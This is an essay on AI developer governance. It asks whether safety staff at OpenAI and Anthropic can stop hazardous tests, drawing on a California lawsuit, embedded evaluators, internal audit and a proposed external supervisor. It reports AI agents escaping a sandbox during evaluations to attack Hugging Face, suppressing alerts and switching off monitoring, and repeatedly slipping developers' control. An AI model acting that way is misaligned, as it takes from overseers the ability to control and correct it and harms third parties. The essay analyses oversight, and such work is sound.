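Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. New models can speed up the building of their successors, so a flaw in one could affect the next before anyone has found it. The wait would give staff a chance to examine the model first. But a waiting period that expires automatically is much weaker than a hold point at a British nuclear site. If staff find something worrying late in the two weeks, the rule protects people only if somebody has the power to extend the wait.

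### Robinson's essay and California's lawsuit

David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped to draft its Preparedness Framework, criticised the company in The Atlantic in October. The workplace news site People Matters quotes Robinson as saying that "frontier labs need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with layers of protection and slow, careful planning. Robinson objects in particular to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Robinson thinks that a culture that hurries from one launch to the next cannot take enough care, and that specific rules or new laws will not be enough to change it.

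A spokesperson replied that OpenAI does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The reply is fair in that OpenAI had done both within the previous three months, but it does not address the complaint about daily work. The two teams that missed each other's warnings in June did not realise that they needed to slow down, so they were not waiting for permission to do so.

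Robinson's comparison with nuclear power also supports formal rules more than the essay does. British nuclear operators may well have a careful culture, but they can also lose their licences.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company misled the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and Bonta called the July attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Three allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bear directly on who could have stopped the tests:

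- OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, in the weeks before the attack.
- It broke its own internal policies and went on testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all of them.

OpenAI has admitted most of the first allegation. The second would be the most important if the state can prove it, because it would mean that somebody knew a rule applied and went ahead anyway. Preventing that requires a person who can refuse, whereas a missed warning calls for better communication. The complaint's opening pages do not identify the policies or the people who allegedly broke them, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

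The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the state, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI said in August that its own alert on July 19 started the investigation, which connected the agents to the attack the next day. By then, Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, which makes OpenAI look less unusual but does not show that its tests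 were safe.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If an agent can do that, no one's 30-minute period ever starts, and even the most independent safety officer would have nothing to act on.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. A court could therefore make a developer accept conditions on its tests, which no American agency can do at present. But it would act months or years after the harm, and would have to learn the technical facts from the two sides in the case.

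### Who made each stop

| Episode | Who objected, and with what authority | Who decided | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nobody beforehand; the joint board's approval was required | Microsoft | The test went ahead |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Four directors, with full legal authority | The board | Staff and Microsoft forced a reversal within five days |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Employees, with none | OpenAI's leadership | Release on schedule |
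| Evaluations, June 2026 | Nobody, though an alert reached staff who could stop the run | On-call staff | The evaluation continued |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Worried researchers, by second-hand report | OpenAI's management | A two-week pause |
| Training, September 2026 | Nobody named | OpenAI's management | A halt until management was confident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers, with the power to advise | OpenAI's management | The model was held back |
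| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | Nobody named | The chief executive | A delay of at least six weeks |

The public record contains no case in which a safety body inside an AI developer successfully blocked something management wanted to do. Management made or accepted every lasting decision to stop a test or release. Only OpenAI's directors, in 2023, acted against a chief executive's wishes, and they were trying to remove him because they did not trust him, not to stop a test or release.

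One could reply that it doesn't matter who stops a dangerous run as long as it stops. An operator who listens is better than one who must be forced, and Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves warn against using the number of stops as a score. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. GPT-6.1 Astra may be a success by that measure.

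But OpenAI's stops all came when it had unusually strong reasons to stop. After July, it temporarily bore a much larger share of the harm from its own mistakes, because reporters, state attorneys general and its own researchers were watching, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Management could be expected to be careful then. A safety authority's powers matter more in a quieter year, when a competitor has just released a better model and the only evidence of danger is one team's odd test result.

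Researchers can also resign, a power that appears in no framework. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". If Freedman is right, the fear of further departures helped cause OpenAI's August pause. But this power is an unreliable protection, since the most effective threat to resign in OpenAI's history, in 2023, restored the chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

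### Whether anyone outside would know

The absence of a recorded veto is weaker evidence than it looks. If OpenAI's head of safety had refused a training run in October and the research leaders had given in, outsiders would have seen at most a delay, which companies have for many reasons, or an announcement that "we" had decided to wait. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been such a case.

Safety objections that management ignores are more likely to become public than those it accepts, because the people who raised them have a reason to resign or talk to reporters. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of objections that were ignored, since it misses some that quietly stopped a test or release. Cases where management itself decided to stop are the easiest to find, because the company gets credit for announcing them.

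Official channels do not fill the gap either. European rules require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The model that did most of the damage in July was for internal research and was never put on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). Their 91 pages therefore leave out May and June, when staff saw the first signs and decided not to stop. By late September OpenAI had published six reports of worrying behaviour besides the Hugging Face attack. The number it gave the attorney general was more than ten times as high, though the two counts may use different definitions.

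ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI agreed in November to admit outside assessors, and that METR will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors may learn how staff handle an alarm, but California's lawsuit is a more likely source of information about last summer's decisions. Sutskever testified about the 2023 dismissal almost two years later, and only because Musk had sued. If California's case reaches sworn testimony, the state's lawyers can ask the people who were on call on June 27 what they knew and whom they would have had to persuade.

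## Whether safety staff at AI developers can hold independent power

No safety officer at an AI developer is publicly known to have blocked a test or release that management wanted. There are several reasons to think none could, and there is a reply to each.

### The case against

An AI developer hires and pays its safety staff and can dismiss them. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact at OpenAI, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings was improper sharing of information in a safety collaboration. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair, but other employees who deal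 with outside investigators will have noticed them.

An AI developer could limit its own power to dismiss anyone who holds a safety veto by requiring the board's approval, as EU rules do for a bank's head of risk. Safety researchers also have other places to work. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the attack, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Such alternatives make dismissal less frightening, but they don't stop a developer from removing someone who won't give way.

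The second difficulty is that no regulator backs most of the safety staff's decisions. British nuclear operators listen to their internal safety teams partly because the government can order a shutdown. California's maximum fine for violating a safety framework is $1 million, which is less than the cost of a two-and-a-half-hour delay if delaying a model costs $10 million a day.

Other outsiders can back a safety officer, though. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with each other, examined its members when rumours spread. It published what it found and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as evidence that supervision can start with a contract and become law later. Expulsion hurt because a bank needed the others to do business. AI developers depend on cloud providers,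 insurers and large customers rather than on each other, and those companies could insist on supervision.

If one company stops, its rivals will continue, so it may lose its lead without making the world any safer. It also has expensive commitments to meet. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months.

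How much competition weakens the case for a veto depends on the harm. Stopping a test or release avoids an expected harm of p × H × (1 − r), where p is again the probability of an accident, H is the harm it would cause, and r is the chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway. If a company withholds a model that helps amateurs to hack, and a rival is 90% likely to release an equally helpful one, it prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. But if the danger is that the company's own agents escape during a test and attack a stranger's computers, r is close to zero. Competition is therefore a serious argument against a veto over releases but a poor one against a veto over hazardous tests.

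Safety staff at AI developers also lack an agreed, measurable limit to enforce, such as the casualty limits in rocketry, and developers revise the limits they set for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time its models reached the danger level it calls ASL-3, it would define the next level, including tests for warning signs. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy described the next level's thresholds only in general terms and left out the warning-sign tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024, so a safety officer who wanted to enforce the original promise would have had no current rule to cite.

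But people can refuse a test without a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe. Nevada's containment panel never said what probability it meant by "high confidence". Many conditions for a safe AI test are also easy to check, such as whether the test network has a route to the internet and whether the monitors are on. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI made that decision without a numerical limit, then used the failures to write new tests. A written limit would mainly help a safety officer whose managers disagree with a decision to stop.

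Finally, companies may build models faster than anyone can check them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. One outside assessment now starting at OpenAI will take four months. If one team reviewed every model in order and each full review took that long, the fourth model would wait more than a month for its review to begin. AI is also speeding up development. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 26% of the company's AI research and development work, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

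AI can speed up the checking too, but not yet reliably. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

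Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. The company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before the next big step. If a slow review held up the next model, the company would have a good reason to pay for more reviewers. The rule is sensible, but it works only if somebody can make the company wait, and it is unclear whether anybody has that power. Speed is therefore the hardest of these objections to answer.

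### Integration and separation

OpenAI moved its safety teams under its research organisation so that they could influence models earlier, which is a good reason. If a 60-day training run rewards the model for something dangerous, a safety researcher who works with the training team may notice on day 3, when restarting would lose three days of work. A separate reviewer who finds the flaw at the end has to ask the company to discard all 60 days. Managers will accept the researcher's advice far more readily than a veto at that stage.

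Insiders also see things that a test of the finished model cannot reveal. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

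These arguments show that safety staff need to know what is happening inside research, but not that they should report to the head of research. Apollo, for instance, wants outsiders to see as much of the company as an employee does without becoming employees.

The argument for separation is about what happens when managers reject safety advice. A researcher who has spent months helping a training run succeed will find it hard to refuse the last test before release, especially if the person waiting for the results decides on promotions. Proximity alone did not protect OpenAI, even though the team that saw agents misbehaving in May was inside the company. Naval Reactors combined design and oversight successfully, but its director served for eight years and had no product to sell.

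A developer could get most of both benefits by separating advice from challenge, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. Most safety researchers could stay in research, while a small office reporting to a board committee holds the power to refuse. That office would need the right to see whatever the researchers see, and would need to exchange staff with them every year or two to keep its knowledge of the models current.

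OpenAI's September guidelines provide some independent authority by letting the head of safety veto a training run, but that person also runs the teams that give advice and still reports to a research executive.

### Internal audit

An internal audit team, which listed companies and banks commonly have, could form part of such an office. In 2024, Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, was among the first to argue that an audit team could examine risks at AI developers that tests of individual models miss. Schuett also warned that audits could slow releases, that the auditors would need rare expertise, and that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company that its founders still run.

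Gomez and colleagues identified three areas the team could examine. The first is whether tests for dangerous abilities measure what the model can really do. Checking this gives the most direct evidence, but it needs the scarcest specialists, and the results go out of date as soon as people find new ways to trick the model. The second is the access controls, monitoring and incident response around the model. The third is governance, meaning who approves a release, how concerns reach senior people and how managers override controls. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

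An audit of the surrounding systems might have prevented the July attack. Without knowing anything about how the model worked, an auditor could have compared lists of running and monitored jobs and found that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for the summer evaluations. An annual audit would probably have come at the wrong time, but Gomez and colleagues also consider continuous auditing, which suits this kind of check much better.

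The company can employ all the auditors, hire an outside firm, or have a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement because the company can show its most sensitive information only to employees, while the outside specialists add credibility.

In every version, the auditors can only report. Their influence depends on whether the directors want to hear bad news and will act on it. Internal audit is therefore a good way to check whether somebody else's veto works, but it can't replace that veto.

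### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later, Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how embedded evaluators could observe a model during training, talk to employees and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

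Accenture is large enough for the job but has little independence from Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also agreed in 2025 to form a group of 30,000 people trained on Claude to help clients use AI, and it sells a security product that runs on Claude. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. Accenture clearly does not meet their standard that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the companies it assesses.

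METR comes closer. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

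OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe some of the terms, and thezvi collected others.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with pre-approved staff to talk to |
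| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but only for that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

The first dispute is about money and commercial ties. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI covers only its computing and workspace. Goodfire looks more like a contractor. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi.

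Apollo's limited access to staff is a bigger problem. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an engineer who had seen a colleague ignore an alarm could hardly report it in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Apollo is not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

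Redactions matter most for models that OpenAI has not released. Transluce may not publish any results about models used only internally, like the one that did most of the damage in July. If it found a similar danger in another such model, the public would not learn of it from the report. But the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full version. Transluce's findings may be most useful to that committee, which can delay a release but has few analysts of its own.

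Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a longer assessment in early 2027, covering how test results affect release decisions, a question that bears more directly on who holds power in the company. As thezvi points out, none of the current assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

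Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the responsibility for safety on each company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports him saying that a company should not release a product if it lacks confidence in the product's safety. That is good advice, but the July attack came from a test of a model that was not a product, and the people running the test were confident enough to continue.

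*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. By that standard, METR's place at Anthropic is a reasonable start, but a six-week visit is not. Neither arrangement gives assessors the power to stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may not achieve much if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

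### A supervisor who can stop things

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison leaves out what makes bank inspectors effective. The bank does not choose whether to pay them. They can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows the sequence in advance. Ultimately, the supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw the bank's licence.

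They propose a similar team inside each AI developer. All the developers would pay into one fund managed by an independent body, so no company could punish its supervisors by cutting their budget. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop a test or release would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

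The supervisor could stop three things:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, a restricted test environment

An emergency stop would expire after a short time unless the independent body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly. These limits would make needless stops less damaging. The supervisor would publish every override with a name and a reason. It would also record its own decisions not to act, because supervisors can fail by doing too little. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

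The short list would not have covered OpenAI's summer evaluations. They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, so nobody would have asked the supervisor for permission to let the agents out. The list should also include starting any test of a dangerous ability and restarting the test after an alarm.

A contract is also weakest when the stakes are highest because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit, a company told to stop years of work could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They expect that lasting supervision will need a law. Until then, they propose that the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign is not the only one bound. The independent body does not exist yet, and no developer has agreed to the plan. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopt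 the plan.

| | Internal audit | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Proposed supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints it | The company | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff | Someone other than the company |
| Who pays | The company | METR's own donors | Transluce, apart from computing and workspace | A fund from all developers |
| What it sees | In principle, everything | About what risk staff see, with exceptions | Selected models, tests and records | What an employee sees |
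| What it can stop | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Three kinds of action |
| Who can overrule it | Managers and the board can ignore its advice | Managers can ignore its advice | Managers can ignore its advice | Whoever the published rules name |
| Whether anyone must report an override | To the board, if the audit covers overrides | No, but METR can publish its criticism | No, but the board's committee gets the full report | Yes, in public |

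The supervisor is the strongest of the four designs, but it is the only one that requires companies to give up a decision. The others could still be useful to it, since a supervisor would need an auditor's records and an evaluator's expertise to defend stopping a test or release.

### A hacking test and a chief executive in a hurry

Suppose a developer plans to test how well its new model can hack by letting 1,000 agents attack a simulated company network for five days. The head of the evaluations team is the test operator, and the developer gives the five powers to other people.

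| Power | Who holds it | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the rules | Containment engineer | Requires a sealed network and a monitor on every agent |
| Permission to start | Test controller | Checks both conditions, then releases the computing power |
| Stopping the test | Safety officer on call | Pauses the agents if nobody can explain an alarm |
| Granting waivers | Containment engineer | Decides whether the test may break a rule |
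| Inspection | Internal auditors and an embedded evaluator | Check the set-up beforehand and the logs afterwards |

The containment engineer, the controller and the safety officer report to the board's safety committee. Two days before the test, the evaluations team finds that the monitor does not work with the new test software. Fixing it would delay the test by three days, so the team asks for a waiver. The engineer refuses. The chief executive has promised investors a release date and wants to go ahead.

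Suppose each day of delay costs $10 million, and running the test without the monitor adds a 1-in-200 chance of an escape that does $10 billion of harm. Waiting three days costs $30 million and avoids an expected $50 million of harm, so the test should wait. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss from proceeding is $5 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the chief executive has a financial reason to proceed.

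The easiest way to bypass the controller is to tell another engineer to start the test. This works if the controller's permission is only a signature on a form, but not if the computers will not run the test without a digital key that only the controller holds.

The chief executive could instead argue that the monitoring rule was never meant for this kind of test. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it settled a similar question about its own framework in its favour. The containment engineer, who wrote the rule, should therefore also decide what it covers.

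The company's third option is to replace the engineer with somebody more flexible. To prevent this, the safety committee would have to approve the dismissal. The test would also have to stay on hold while the post was empty, or the company could run the test by not filling it.

A named superior should be able to overrule the engineer openly, because the engineer may be wrong. The safety committee is a better choice than the chief executive, who promised the release date. If the chief executive keeps this power, they should have to give the committee and the embedded evaluator a written reason at least a day before the test, so they have time to object. A written record would also make it harder for the company to avoid paying if the agents escaped. But in this example, waiting would be cheaper for the company only if its share of the harm rose from 10% to over 60%.

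These rules have to apply again if an alarm interrupts the test. In July, OpenAI repaired the system its agents had damaged and resumed the evaluations. Under these rules, the evaluations team would need the controller's permission to restart, and the controller would first ask what had caused the alarm.

If all of this holds, the chief executive still has to persuade the safety committee, and this is the step most likely to fail. The committee's members are directors of the company that wants the results. If they refuse, the chief executive can try to get them replaced. OpenAI's board quickly lost such a fight in 2023, when the company's staff and main investor backed the chief executive. No American agency could forbid the test. The embedded evaluator could object but, under terms like Transluce's, could not publish results about a model that only employees use.

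An outside supervisor could still refuse if the contract covered hazardous tests. The chief executive could then withdraw the company from the contract, but with even a week's notice period, the monitor would be working before the company was free to run the test without it.
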